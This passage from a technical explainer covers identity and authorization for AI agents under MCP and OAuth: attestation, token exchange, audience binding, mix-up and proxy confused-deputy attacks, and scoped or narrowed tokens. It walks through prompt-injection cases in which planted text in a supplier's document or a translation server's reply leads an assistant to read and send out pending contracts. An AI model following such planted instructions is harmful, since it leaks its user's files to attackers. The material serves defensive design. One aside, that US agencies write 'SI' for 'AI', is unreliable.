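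4. The helper compares the answers with entries that an administrator registered in advance.
5. If they match, the software receives a short-lived signed document with a name such as `spiffe://corp.example/office-assistant`. When the document is a certificate, a private key comes with it.

The software can then present the document to the authorization server, which checks the signature. The software fetches a new document before the old one expires, and a copy found in last month's logs will already have expired.

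The proof is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Someone with full control of the machine can impersonate any program on it. If the assistant had a tool for running shell commands, a command that ran under the same account and from the same image as the assistant could also match the same entries. The attacker could then obtain the assistant's identity document and perhaps send it elsewhere. To prevent this, the developer would have to run such commands under a separate account with no identity of its own.

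All of this also depends on the security of the key that signs the documents. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. No check on the machine or the process can stop such an attack, because the forged tokens carry a valid signature. The playbook, which NIST finalized in September 2026, covers how to protect signing keys, limit their use and verify tokens.

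### Putting both names in one token

An attested identity shows which program is calling but not that it is working for Ana. Token exchange combines the two facts. Under the protocol from Jones and colleagues, the assistant's software sends the authorization server a `subject_token` that represents Ana and an `actor_token` that represents the assistant. The server validates both and can return a token like this one, shown without its signature:

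```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.corp.example",
  "aud": "https://files.corp.example",
  "sub": "ana@corp.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://corp.example/office-assistant"
  },
  "scope": "files.read",
  "exp": 1793000000
}
```

Here `iss` is the authorization server that issued the token, `aud` is the token's audience, and `exp` is when it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970. If the software sends only Ana's token, it can get at most impersonation, not delegation. Even if it also sends a token for the assistant, whether the new token names the assistant depends on the authorization server's policy.

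Ana's original token can also contain a `may_act` claim that identifies who may act for her. If another program steals that token and tries to exchange it, the authorization server can refuse because the program is not the one named in the claim. This works only if the server authenticates the program making the request. Jones and colleagues warn that without this step, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

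Now suppose that the assistant asks a second agent, a chart maker, to draw a chart of the quarterly figures. The assistant calls it with a token intended for the chart maker. The chart maker should not forward that token to the file store, so it exchanges it for a new one, which includes these claims:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://files.corp.example",
  "sub": "ana@corp.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://corp.example/chart-maker",
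    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://corp.example/office-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` names the current actor, and each `act` nested inside it names an earlier one. The file store can log the whole chain, but under the standard it must base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. It must therefore treat this request as if Ana had called the chart maker herself.

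This rule allows a new confused deputy. Suppose the company lets the chart maker read the pending contracts to plot future spending, but denies the assistant access to them. A compromised assistant could ask the chart maker to open a contract and put its text in a caption. The nested claim would record how this happened, but the file store could not use it to refuse the request.

The authorization server can prevent this during the exchange by limiting the new token to files that the assistant can also read. However, the assistant's token for the chart maker may not contain enough information to set that limit, because scopes are specific to each service and one such as `charts.create` doesn't specify which files a chart requires. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one attempt to carry this context along a chain of calls so that rights become narrower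 as agents pass them on.

Revoking a token doesn't automatically revoke the tokens issued in exchange for it. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the old and new tokens. If the company cancels Ana's original token, the chart maker's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass on the cancellation. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts for one minute, which keeps this gap short.

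### Applications that a service has never met

SPIFFE works most easily when one organization controls both the client and the server, but many MCP clients connect to tool servers whose authorization servers have no record of them. An administrator could register each client by hand. Clients could also register themselves automatically, but the authorization server would then have to store a record for every short-lived client that registers.

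*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes Client ID Metadata Documents as the now-common way for a client to identify itself to an authorization server. The client's identifier is the web address of a file that describes the application. When the client asks for access, the server fetches the file and applies its own policy to the contents. The two sides need no earlier contact or shared secret.

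Such a document identifies an application but does not authenticate a particular running copy of it. The document's address is public, so a malicious program can send it too. The authorization server provides some protection by returning the result of Ana's sign-in only to locations listed in the document. But if the genuine assistant is a desktop program, the listed location may be on Ana's computer, where other programs can also listen. Ana might then see the familiar name on the consent screen and approve an impostor.

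Dissanayaka adds that attribution to a user comes from the grant, the token and the audit trail, not from the metadata document. A server can reasonably use the document to decide which name to display and which applications to refuse, but it should not treat the document as proof that an unmodified assistant is running.

The July 2026 version of MCP also keeps client credentials bound to the authorization server that issued them, according to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026). The assistant therefore can't present credentials from the company's server to another authorization server that a malicious tool server recommends.

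### Letting the employer decide

In ordinary OAuth, Ana approves each application at each service, and her employer may never find out. Enterprise-managed authorization moves this decision to the company's identity provider, the system through which employees sign in. It uses a signed document called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is the signed format of the sample tokens above.)

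Suppose that the company rents its file store from an outside provider with its own authorization server. The process then has these steps:

1. Ana signs in to the assistant through her company's identity provider, and the assistant's software receives a token that identifies her.
2. The software asks the identity provider to exchange this token for an ID-JAG addressed to the file store's authorization server.
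3. The identity provider checks whether company policy lets this application use the file store for Ana. If so, it signs a short-lived grant that names her and the application.
4. The software gives the grant to the file store's authorization server, which verifies the signature and issues its own access token.

The company now has one place to approve the assistant or cut it off. If the company withdraws approval, the identity provider stops issuing grants, although access tokens the file store has already accepted may keep working until they expire.

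Ana no longer has to approve each connection. NIST warns that users who see too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them, so removing a routine prompt may weaken security only slightly. But a compromised assistant can then open a new connection without Ana noticing, if company policy permits it. The company should therefore approve specific services for the assistant rather than every service Ana can use.

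### What a hash of the agent can show

Registration and attestation establish which program is running, but the same program with a different prompt or different tools may behave like a different agent. Goswami proposes including the prompt and tools in the agent's identity. Agentic JWT does this with a hash of the agent's prompt template, its configuration, and the name, signature and description of each tool. The hash is a short value computed from this text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different value.

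Whenever the agent needs a token, a small library inside its software computes the hash. Goswami calls this library a shim. The authorization server compares the hash with the value it stored when the company registered the agent. It also checks that the agent may perform the current step of a registered workflow and that the chain of delegation is intact. If all the checks pass, the server issues a token for that agent and step.

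| Event | Does the hash change? |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the assistant's standing instructions | Yes |
| Someone adds a tool or rewrites a tool's description | Yes |
| The assistant opens the supplier's document | No |
| A provider updates the model but keeps its name | No |
| An attacker runs an exact copy of the assistant | No |

The hash helps detect the changes in the top two rows. For example, if it had covered the settings file of the coding agent Amp, the next token request after an injected change would have failed.

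The hash does not detect the planted paragraph itself, because the paragraph leaves the template and tools unchanged. Hashing the entire input would not solve this, since Ana's request and the files it leads to differ each time, and the hash would never match one the company had registered.

The workflow check doesn't help much here either, because the theft uses the same steps as Ana's normal task, in the same order. The services could tell the two apart if the token also named the permitted file and recipient, and if Ana rather than the model specified them. But that would be a rule about arguments, and it would work equally well without the hash.

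The shim runs on the client's side and reports a checksum of its own code to show that nobody has altered it, but an altered shim could presumably report the checksum of the official release instead. Goswami offers a stronger option that uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that can sign a measurement of the code it runs. The measurement then no longer depends on the software being checked.

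Goswami also notes that an attacker could copy an agent's code, prompts and tools to obtain the same hash, and proposes refusing duplicate registrations and requiring the application's ordinary credentials as well. In effect, those credentials and keys establish who is calling, and the hash adds a check for unauthorized changes. Goswami reports that a prototype blocked every threat request in its tests with little delay, but leaves a comprehensive evaluation to a later paper.

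### Standards still in progress

Developers can already use SPIFFE and OAuth to build delegation for Ana's assistant within one company. Delegation across companies is harder, partly because existing specifications represent an actor in different ways. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common representation to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards.

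*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* separates three identities that services often merge: `client_id` for the application's registration, `sub` for the person or system that authorizes the access, and `act.sub` for the party that uses it. When several agents share one registration, `client_id` alone can't show which of them opened a file. The April 2026 version is one person's draft, not an agreed standard, and expires on 1 November. NIST lists ID-JAG and Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) as emerging standards that build on OAuth and SPIFFE.

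NIST's project is still at an early stage. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues appeared in February 2026 and consisted largely of open questions, including how to handle an agent's authority to act on someone's behalf. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Respondents disagreed about whether to adapt or replace existing standards, but the larger group wanted to adapt them, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

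That fits the evidence so far, since the missing parts mostly concern how to combine and enforce existing mechanisms. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reviewed responses to a separate NIST enquiry into agent security in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*. They similarly found wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting. A community group of the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, also submitted a response to that enquiry, the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026).

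In October, NIST followed its concept paper with ten design principles, which Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, presents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them. Each agent should have an identity distinct from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide. A November copy of the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments. (US agencies now write "SI", for super intelligence, where they used to write "AI".)

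### A compromised agent keeps its identity

Suppose SPIRE has attested the assistant's process, the hash matches, and the token names both Ana and the assistant. The assistant then opens the supplier's document and proposes to read a pending contract in the finance folder, which it is allowed to read for her. Every identity check correctly succeeds, because the request does come from the assistant working for Ana. Enterprise Security Tech reports on guidance that describes this problem on a larger scale, in which compromised agents approve payments or change contracts while looking legitimate in audit logs.

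Giving the assistant its own identity lets the company apply a narrower policy to it than to Ana, so it can't access the salary list. Once someone notices the theft, the company can also disable the assistant and leave Ana's account working. How much the attacker can take before then depends on the assistant's permissions and how long its existing tokens last.

The log will correctly show that the assistant read the contract on Ana's behalf, but neither of them wrote the instruction. To trace the instruction to the supplier's document, an investigator also needs a record of what the assistant read before it made the call.

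## Binding a token to one service

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. The assistant sends its token to every service it calls, so any of those services could use the token at another service that accepts it.

Suppose the company adds a translation tool, run by an outside firm, so that Ana can send summaries to customers abroad. The firm's tool server accepts tokens from the company's authorization server, as the file store does, and the company adds its address to the network rule. To save work, the assistant's developer obtains one token with no named audience and uses it everywhere. An attacker can then steal a file in four steps:

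1. The assistant sends the translation server a paragraph to translate, along with the token.
2. The firm, or someone who has broken into its server, copies the token.
3. From their own computer, the attacker asks the file store for a pending contract and attaches the copied token.
4. The file store checks the signature and the expiry time, finds nothing wrong and returns the contract.

The log will falsely show that the assistant opened the contract for Ana. The attacker didn't need to plant any text, and the assistant did only what Ana asked. The monitor doesn't help because it checks only the calls the assistant proposes, and the network rule restricts only the assistant's own connections. Only the token's permissions still limit what the attacker can do.

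Dissanayaka calls this failure audience confusion and regards it as the most common exploit in production. The remedy is to name the intended service in the token's `aud` claim and have every service check it. This changes which services accept a token `t`:

| Rule | Services that accept `t` |
|---|---|
| No audience check | Every service that trusts the issuer of `t` |
| Audience check | Only those that `aud(t)` also names |

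If a company has 20 tool servers behind one sign-in system, a hostile server can replay a token at the other 19 under the first rule but at none of them under the second, provided that each token names a single server.

### From a refused request to a bound token

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the part of the MCP specification that covers access to remote servers, sets out how a client obtains such a token. In the revision of 28 July 2026, the process starts with a refusal. The assistant's software contacts the file store without a token and receives this reply:

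```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://files.corp.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="files.read"
```

The first address leads to the file store's *protected resource metadata*, a short public document in a format that the standard RFC 9728 defines. It lists the authorization servers that the file store trusts:

```json
{
  "resource": "https://files.corp.example",
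  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.corp.example"]
}
```

The software then gets the addresses for its requests from a similar document on the authorization server. The model is not involved in these steps, so planted text cannot make the software use a different sign-in page.

A hostile tool server can still put misleading addresses in its metadata, such as `http://169.254.169.254/`, where many cloud machines can fetch their own credentials. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients require encrypted connections, refuse private network addresses and consider sending requests to the listed addresses through a proxy that blocks internal destinations.

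Next, the software opens Ana's browser at the authorization server. The request looks like this, with line breaks added and some fields left out:

```http
GET /authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.corp.example%2Fclient.json
  &scope=files.read
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Ffiles.corp.example
  &code_challenge=...
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

RFC 8707 defines the `resource` parameter, which names the server that will receive the token. The software requesting the token must take this value from the address it intends to contact. If it copied a value supplied by a tool server, a translation server could name a file store and receive a token that the file store would accept.

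The `code_challenge` belongs to a protection called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The software creates a random secret and sends only its hash at this stage. After Ana approves, the authorization server sends her browser back to the assistant with a short-lived authorization code. The software exchanges the code for a token and reveals the secret, so someone who intercepted only the code could not use it:

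```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.corp.example

grant_type=authorization_code
&code=...
&code_verifier=...
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Ffiles.corp.example
```

The `resource` parameter appears again because one approval can cover several services. The first request determines where Ana's approval applies, and the second picks the service for this particular token. The authorization server copies the value into the `aud` claim:

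```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.corp.example",
  "aud": "https://files.corp.example",
  "sub": "ana@corp.example",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.corp.example/client.json",
  "scope": "files.read",
  "exp": 1793000000
}
```

The assistant now repeats its original request with the token in a header. It must send the token with every request and never put it in the web address, where it could end up in logs.

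```http
POST / HTTP/1.1
Host: files.corp.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
```

The file store has to check the audience each time. If the translation firm copies the token that the assistant sent it and tries the earlier attack again, the two requests differ in one respect:

| | The assistant's call | The attacker's replay |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to | `https://files.corp.example` | `https://files.corp.example` |
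| Signature and expiry | Valid | Valid |
| `aud` in the token | `https://files.corp.example` | `https://translate.example` |
| Response | 200, with the file | 401, token refused |

The file store is safe from replayed tokens as long as it checks each token's audience itself and the authorization server sets `aud` correctly. This holds even if the translation server is hostile and doesn't check audiences.

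### Mismatched, missing and multiple audiences

Audience checks compare text, so small differences can make them fail. According to Zuplo's guide *Token audience validation failed*, the audience must match the server's published address character for character, including any trailing slash. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) reports an open-source project in which a mismatched claim made validation fail and blocked legitimate requests.

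When such errors appear, correcting the address in the configuration is safer than loosening the comparison. A check that accepts any audience beginning with `https://files.corp.example` would repeat the `notcorp.example` mistake, because it would also accept a token for an attacker's server at `https://files.corp.example.evil.example`.

The `aud` claim can also hold a list. A token that lists both the file store and the translation server passes the check at each, so the translation firm can replay it at the file store as before. A similar problem arises when tool servers share a host. If the file tools are at `https://tools.corp.example/files` and the translator is at `https://tools.corp.example/translate`, a token for `https://tools.corp.example` may work at both. Under the specification, clients should therefore use the most specific address they can.

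Some tokens have no audience claim. According to Zuplo, access tokens from Amazon Cognito, a widely used sign-in service, lack an `aud` claim unless the client asked for a resource binding. Other tokens are opaque strings with no readable claims, so the server has to ask the authorization server whom they are for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) allows for both cases by requiring a server to find its name in the audience claim or verify in some other way that it is the intended recipient. If the server can do neither, it must reject the token. A server that accepts a token with no audience claim without this check may be accepting one issued for another service.

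### Why a server must not forward the token it received

Suppose the file store answers `search_files` by calling a separate search service at `https://search.corp.example`. The file store's developer could save some effort by having it forward the assistant's token to the search service, but MCP forbids this practice, which is known as *token passthrough*.

The forwarded token would work only if the search service accepted tokens whose audience is the file store. Anyone with such a token could then call the search service directly and avoid the file store's limits, such as a cap on requests per hour. Forwarding also gives the search service a valid token for the file store, so an attacker who broke into the search service could use it to read files. The search service would also log the request as coming from the assistant, although the file store sent it.

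Instead, the file store acts as an OAuth client and gets a separate token from the authorization server that the search service trusts. This token has `https://search.corp.example` as its audience. If the search service needs to know that the request is on Ana's behalf, the file store can use token exchange to get a token that still names her.

Dissanayaka writes that refusing passthrough keeps authority from spreading from one service to the next. That is true of the token that would have been passed on, but the file store can still misuse its own authority. If the file store's token for the search service covers every document in the company, the file store must check who is asking and restrict the results, just as a shared assistant with a service account must.

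The prohibition has not eliminated the practice. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* describes token faults, including cases where servers forward tokens upstream without proper verification.

### Proxies that share one client ID

Some MCP servers mainly connect agents to a service that another company runs. For example, a proxy might offer Ana's online calendar as a set of tools. The proxy is a resource server to the assistant and a client to the calendar company, and it uses one fixed client ID with the company whichever agent is calling.

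This arrangement can turn the proxy into a confused deputy, as Model Context Protocol's security guide explains. The attack requires that the proxy let unknown clients register themselves and that it not ask for Ana's consent to each one. The calendar company's authorization server must also remember her earlier approval in a browser cookie. It then works like this:

1. Ana connects her assistant to the calendar through the proxy and approves the access. The calendar company stores a cookie recording that she has approved the proxy's client ID.
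2. The attacker registers a program with the proxy and gives an address of their own as the place to send authorization codes.
3. The attacker sends Ana a link that starts a sign-in for that program.
4. Ana clicks it, and the proxy sends her browser on to the calendar company under the usual client ID.
5. The calendar company finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
6. The proxy completes the sign-in and sends its own authorization code to the attacker's address.
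7. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use Ana's calendar through the proxy.

Ana approved her assistant, but the calendar company recorded approval for the proxy and so for every program behind it. Audience binding doesn't prevent the attack because the attacker gets a genuine token for the proxy. PKCE doesn't help either, since the attacker started the sign-in and holds the secret.

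To fix this, the proxy must obtain the user's consent separately for each client before it contacts the calendar company. It must keep a list of the client IDs each user has approved. Its consent page must name the program, list the access it requests and show the address that will receive the code. If the proxy remembers consent in a cookie, the cookie must identify the client, because one that records only "Ana has consented" would again let one client use consent given to another. The proxy must also compare return addresses exactly.

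The July 2026 revision deprecates dynamic client registration, which the attacker's program uses to get its client ID in step 2, but proxies that still support it remain exposed. Its replacement, Client ID Metadata Documents, probably doesn't remove the need for consent. An attacker could publish such a document for their own program, and a proxy that accepts unknown clients might treat that program like any other client.

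Many servers have some of these weaknesses. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 119 public servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. Of these servers, 81 also act as an OAuth client to another service, as the calendar proxy does. Of the 119, 114 let an anonymous program register any return address, and 72 did not show the user where the code would go.

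Zhou and colleagues selected only servers that support dynamic registration and that they could test from start to finish, so these proportions do not apply to all MCP servers. They did not count how many servers were open to the complete proxy attack. Even without the cookie, an attacker can exploit open registration by persuading someone to approve a program with a familiar name. The researchers confirmed the vulnerable behaviour without taking over anyone's account. Seven of the nine public vulnerability identifiers they received concern open registration.

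A related flaw involves how a proxy tracks where to send Ana after she returns from the other company. Forty of the 81 servers put this return address in a field that passes through her browser. Seven servers accepted an altered address in that field, which would let an attacker redirect her authorization code. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the address on the server and sending only a random reference to it through the browser.

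### Checking which authorization server answered

The assistant may use several authorization servers, because each tool server specifies which ones it accepts. In a *mix-up attack*, an attacker who controls one authorization server tries to obtain an authorization code that another one issued.

Suppose the translation firm stops using the company's sign-in system and names its own authorization server, `https://login.translate.example`. When Ana reconnects the tool, the assistant opens her browser at that address. The server is hostile and immediately redirects her to the company's authorization server with a request, made in the assistant's name, for access to the file store. The attacker can write this request because the assistant's client ID is public and the PKCE hash was in the request that Ana's browser just delivered.

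Ana sees her company's real sign-in page and the name of her own assistant, so she approves. The company's authorization server returns a code to the assistant. The assistant treats the code as coming from the translation firm's authorization server and sends it there to be exchanged, along with the PKCE secret. The attacker now has both and can exchange them at the company's authorization server for a file-store token. The exchange would fail if the assistant also had to prove its identity with a key that it never reveals. However, many MCP clients run on people's own computers and cannot keep such a key safe.

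Audience binding doesn't help here either, because the token really is for the file store. RFC 9207 defends against the attack by having the authorization server add its own address to the response, in a parameter called `iss`. Before opening the browser, the assistant's software records which server should respond. In this case it recorded `https://login.translate.example`, but the response contains `https://login.corp.example`, so the software must discard the response without sending the code anywhere.

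The July 2026 revision made this check mandatory for clients whenever `iss` is present. According to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), this closes a mix-up vulnerability. If `iss` is missing, the client must reject the response if the expected server's metadata indicates that the server includes `iss`. Otherwise, the client continues.

An attacker can exploit that last case. In a mix-up attack, the expected server is the attacker's, and its metadata can omit the promise to send `iss`. The attack then succeeds if the company's authorization server doesn't send `iss`. Under the specification, authorization servers *should* send it, and this is expected to become a requirement. Until then, the company should check that its own server includes the parameter.

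### Gaps in the specification

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can follow the protocol and still accept calls from anyone. For remote servers that support authorization, following MCP's authorization rules is recommended but not required. The strict requirements on token audiences and token forwarding apply only if the developer adopts those rules.

The scheme does not cover local tool servers, which the assistant's software starts as programs on the same computer and exchanges messages with directly. Under the specification, these servers should take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design* that local servers run under the user's identity and inherit both the file system and these settings.

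A hostile local server therefore doesn't need to replay a token. If the developer put the mail password and a database key in the same environment, a translation program started in that environment could read both. To limit this, the developer can give each program only the credentials it needs and run it in a sandbox, which blocks access to other files and settings.

A third gap is that some authorization servers don't support `resource`. The client must send the parameter anyway, which does no harm and will start to work if the server adds support. Until then, the token may have no audience or a broad one such as `https://corp.example`, and the file store has to refuse it or confirm the intended recipient another way. The assistant's requests don't show whether binding works, so an owner has to check the tokens that come back.

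Model Context Protocol's draft of the next revision leaves the rules on audiences, forwarding and consent as they are.

### What surveys of deployed servers measured

The first MCP specification, from November 2024, had no authentication requirements for remote servers. The March 2025 version added OAuth, and the June 2025 version required servers that use it to check each token's audience. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this rapid change may explain why security varies so much between servers. Many developers seem to have built just enough of the sign-in process to make a connection work.

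They found 7,973 live servers on the public internet through two search engines for connected devices:

| Access control | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers the researchers examined by hand appeared to be tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 internal records.

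Padilla reports a lower rate of OAuth use, with 91.8% of the 414 public servers he tested in July 2026 lacking it. The two surveys found their servers in different ways and reached very different numbers of them, so the gap does not show that OAuth use fell. A server without OAuth is not necessarily open, since it may use a fixed key. The set of servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

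Neither survey tested whether servers check a token's audience. WorkOS (2026), which sells sign-in software, writes that the `resource` parameter and audience validation are "still widely omitted". The claim is plausible given how many servers lack more basic protections, but it comes from a vendor and is not a measured rate.

The test is hard for outsiders partly because it requires two services that trust the same authorization server, and an account that can get a token for one of them. Such pairs are most common inside companies, which public surveys don't cover. An assistant's owner can easily run the test by requesting a token for the translation server, presenting it to the file store and confirming that the response is 401. The owner should then repeat the test with a token that has no audience.

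### A harmful request to the right service

If all of this works, the assistant holds a separate token for the file store, the mail service and the translation server, and each service rejects the tokens for the other two. The translation firm can no longer use its copy of a token to read the contracts.

The firm that runs the translation server can still try to get the assistant to read the pending contracts. The text the server returns enters the model's input, just as the supplier's document did. The firm could add an instruction below the translated paragraph, telling the assistant to open the contracts and submit them for translation too. If the model follows it, the assistant's software attaches the file-store token to the first request and the translation token to the second. Both audiences are correct, so the file store returns the contracts and the translation server receives their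 text.

Dissanayaka makes the same distinction, writing that OAuth can show that a grant is valid but not that the agent should have wanted to use it. An audience check protects the file store from tokens meant for other services, but it doesn't stop a compromised agent that already has the right token. The operations and files that the token covers determine what the agent can do with it.

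## Limiting what a token permits, for how long and to whom

An audience check determines where a token works. Four other limits, each with its own field in the token, determine what someone can do with it there.

| Limit | Field | Value for Ana's task |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | `scope` | Reading files |
| Time | `exp` | Ten minutes |
| Holder | `cnf` (confirmation) | Whoever has a particular private key |
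| Objects or amounts | `authorization_details` | The finance folder |

Suppose an early version of the assistant asked for full access to the file store for a working day. Its token contained these claims, where `iat` is the time of issue:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://files.corp.example",
  "sub": "ana@corp.example",
  "scope": "files.full",
  "iat": 1793000000,
  "exp": 1793028800
}
```

A token with all four limits looks like this:

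```json
{
  "aud": "https://files.corp.example",
  "sub": "ana@corp.example",
  "scope": "files.read",
  "iat": 1793000000,
  "exp": 1793000600,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy..." },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "https://corp.example/types/files",
    "permissions": [{ "path": "/finance", "access": ["read"] }]
  }]
}
```

If Ana has full access to 40,000 files, and 120 of them are in the finance folder, adding the limits one at a time has these effects:

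| Limits so far | What a thief with a copy of the token can do | What the compromised assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Read, change or delete 40,000 files for up to eight hours | The same |
| Operations | Read 40,000 files for up to eight hours | The same |
| Operations, time | Read 40,000 files for up to ten minutes | Read 40,000 files for as long as its software renews the token |
| Operations, time, objects | Read 120 files for up to ten minutes | Read 120 files for as long as its software renews the token |
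| All four | Nothing | Read 120 files for as long as its software renews the token |

The pending contracts are among the 120 files, so the assistant can still read them.

### Why scopes are too coarse

A scope is a label that a service defines in advance, usually for a kind of operation. For example, `files.read` permits reading every file that Ana can open. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as authorizing an operator without its operands. An ordinary scope can let an agent make bank transfers, but it can't limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob.

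The company could define narrower scopes such as `files.read.finance`, which works for a few fixed folders. Controlling three operations on each of 40,000 files separately would take 120,000 scopes. Amounts of money are even harder to cover, because they vary continuously and some aren't known yet when the user gives approval. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a user asks an agent to transfer a quarter of a bank balance the agent hasn't looked up yet.

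### Asking for one folder

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), define the `authorization_details` parameter, which carries structured data instead of a label. To ask for the finance folder, the assistant's software sends this with its authorization request:

```json
[{
  "type": "https://corp.example/types/files",
  "permissions": [{ "path": "/finance", "access": ["read"] }]
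}]
```

The `type` determines which fields the object may contain, and the authorization server must refuse an unknown type or field. The server shows Ana what the software is requesting and, if she agrees, attaches the details to the token. The file store must then check the path of every requested file against the permitted path. Since the details already include `read`, the `scope` field in the sample token is redundant, and Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that each service use only one of the two forms.

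The same format can limit amounts. One of the standard's examples describes a payment of €123.50 to a single merchant's account. If the bank enforces those details, a compromised agent can't raise the amount or change the payee.

An object that uses the standard's common fields permits every combination of the values it lists. An object with the actions `read` and `write` and the data types `reports` and `drafts` therefore lets the agent overwrite reports. To let the agent read reports but write only drafts, the software must send two objects.

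The software can also request a token with fewer permissions than Ana approved. The authorization server must then check whether the new request really asks for less, but there is no standard way to do this because each service defines its own fields.

Clients also have no standard way to find out which details a service expects. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes machine-readable descriptions of the detail types and a standard error for requests whose details are insufficient. This is an individual's draft from June 2026, so developers currently have to agree on the formats separately with each service.

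Sharma and colleagues object that users can only approve values that are already known, so a task with several steps needs a series of approvals. The objection is too pessimistic for Ana's folder, where one approval covers any number of reads. It does apply to a token for the report alone, because nobody knows which file that is until the assistant has searched. If the model picks the file after reading the supplier's document, the attacker can influence the choice, so Ana or ordinary software would have to pick it instead.

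### Credentials that a holder can narrow

Normally, only the authorization server can issue a narrower token. *Macaroons*, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. Sharma and colleagues explain that a macaroon is a bearer token with conditions called caveats, such as "amount ≤ $100", and that a service honours it only if every caveat is true.

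The design relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and a piece of text. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. With a root key `K`, an identifier `id` and caveats `c_1` to `c_n`, the codes form a chain:

`s_0 = HMAC(K, id)`

`s_i = HMAC(s_{i−1}, c_i)`

The macaroon contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the last code, `s_n`. To add a caveat, the holder uses `s_n` as the key for the next code and passes on the result without `s_n`. To remove the last caveat, the recipient would need `s_{n−1}`, which the macaroon doesn't contain. The service knows `K`, so it can recompute the whole chain and detect any change.

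Suppose the assistant has a macaroon for the finance folder and wants the chart maker to draw the quarterly figures. The assistant's software adds the caveat `file = q3-report` and passes the narrower copy to the chart maker. The chart maker can't use that copy to open a contract, whatever text it reads. The assistant still has the original, so the caveat limits only the chart maker.

### How permissions accumulate in a long session

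An agent that starts with few permissions may need more later. Suppose the developer adds tools for saving files and sharing them by link. Ana asks for a summary in the morning and later tells the assistant to save it. The file store accepts the token as genuine but refuses the operation:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files.write", error="insufficient_scope"
```

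Model Context Protocol calls the next part *step-up authorization*. The assistant's software combines the scope named in the refusal with those it requested before, asks the authorization server for the whole set, and retries the operation. If R_n is the set of scopes that the nth operation needs, the requested set is `S_n = S_{n−1} ∪ R_n`. This set never shrinks during a session:

| Ana's request | Scope it needs | Scopes in the token, if Ana approves |
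|---|---|---|
| 09:00: Summarize the report | `files.read` | `files.read` |
| 11:00: Save the summary | `files.write` | `files.read files.write` |
| 14:00: Create a link for the auditors | `files.share` | `files.read files.write files.share` |

At 16:00, Ana asks for a summary of the supplier's document, which requires only `files.read`. If the document contains an instruction to create a public link to the finance folder, the token now permits that too.

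The specification combines the scopes because a server may name only the scope required for the current operation. A client that then asked for `files.write` alone could receive a token that no longer lets it read. Tabata connects the rule with long-running work, in which an agent may need more privileges as it learns more about the task.

A session can also start with more access than it needs. If the server's first refusal doesn't specify a scope, the client requests every scope listed in the server's metadata. That list is supposed to contain only the scopes required for basic use, but a careless developer may include every scope.

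A compromised agent can trigger a step-up itself. If the planted paragraph makes the assistant propose sharing the folder at 09:00, the file store rejects the call and lists `files.share` as the required scope. A client working for a user should then attempt the step-up. Ana therefore sees a genuine consent page from her own company in the middle of a task she started, so the page should show the call that caused the request. If the company's identity provider approves access without asking her, she may not see a page at all.

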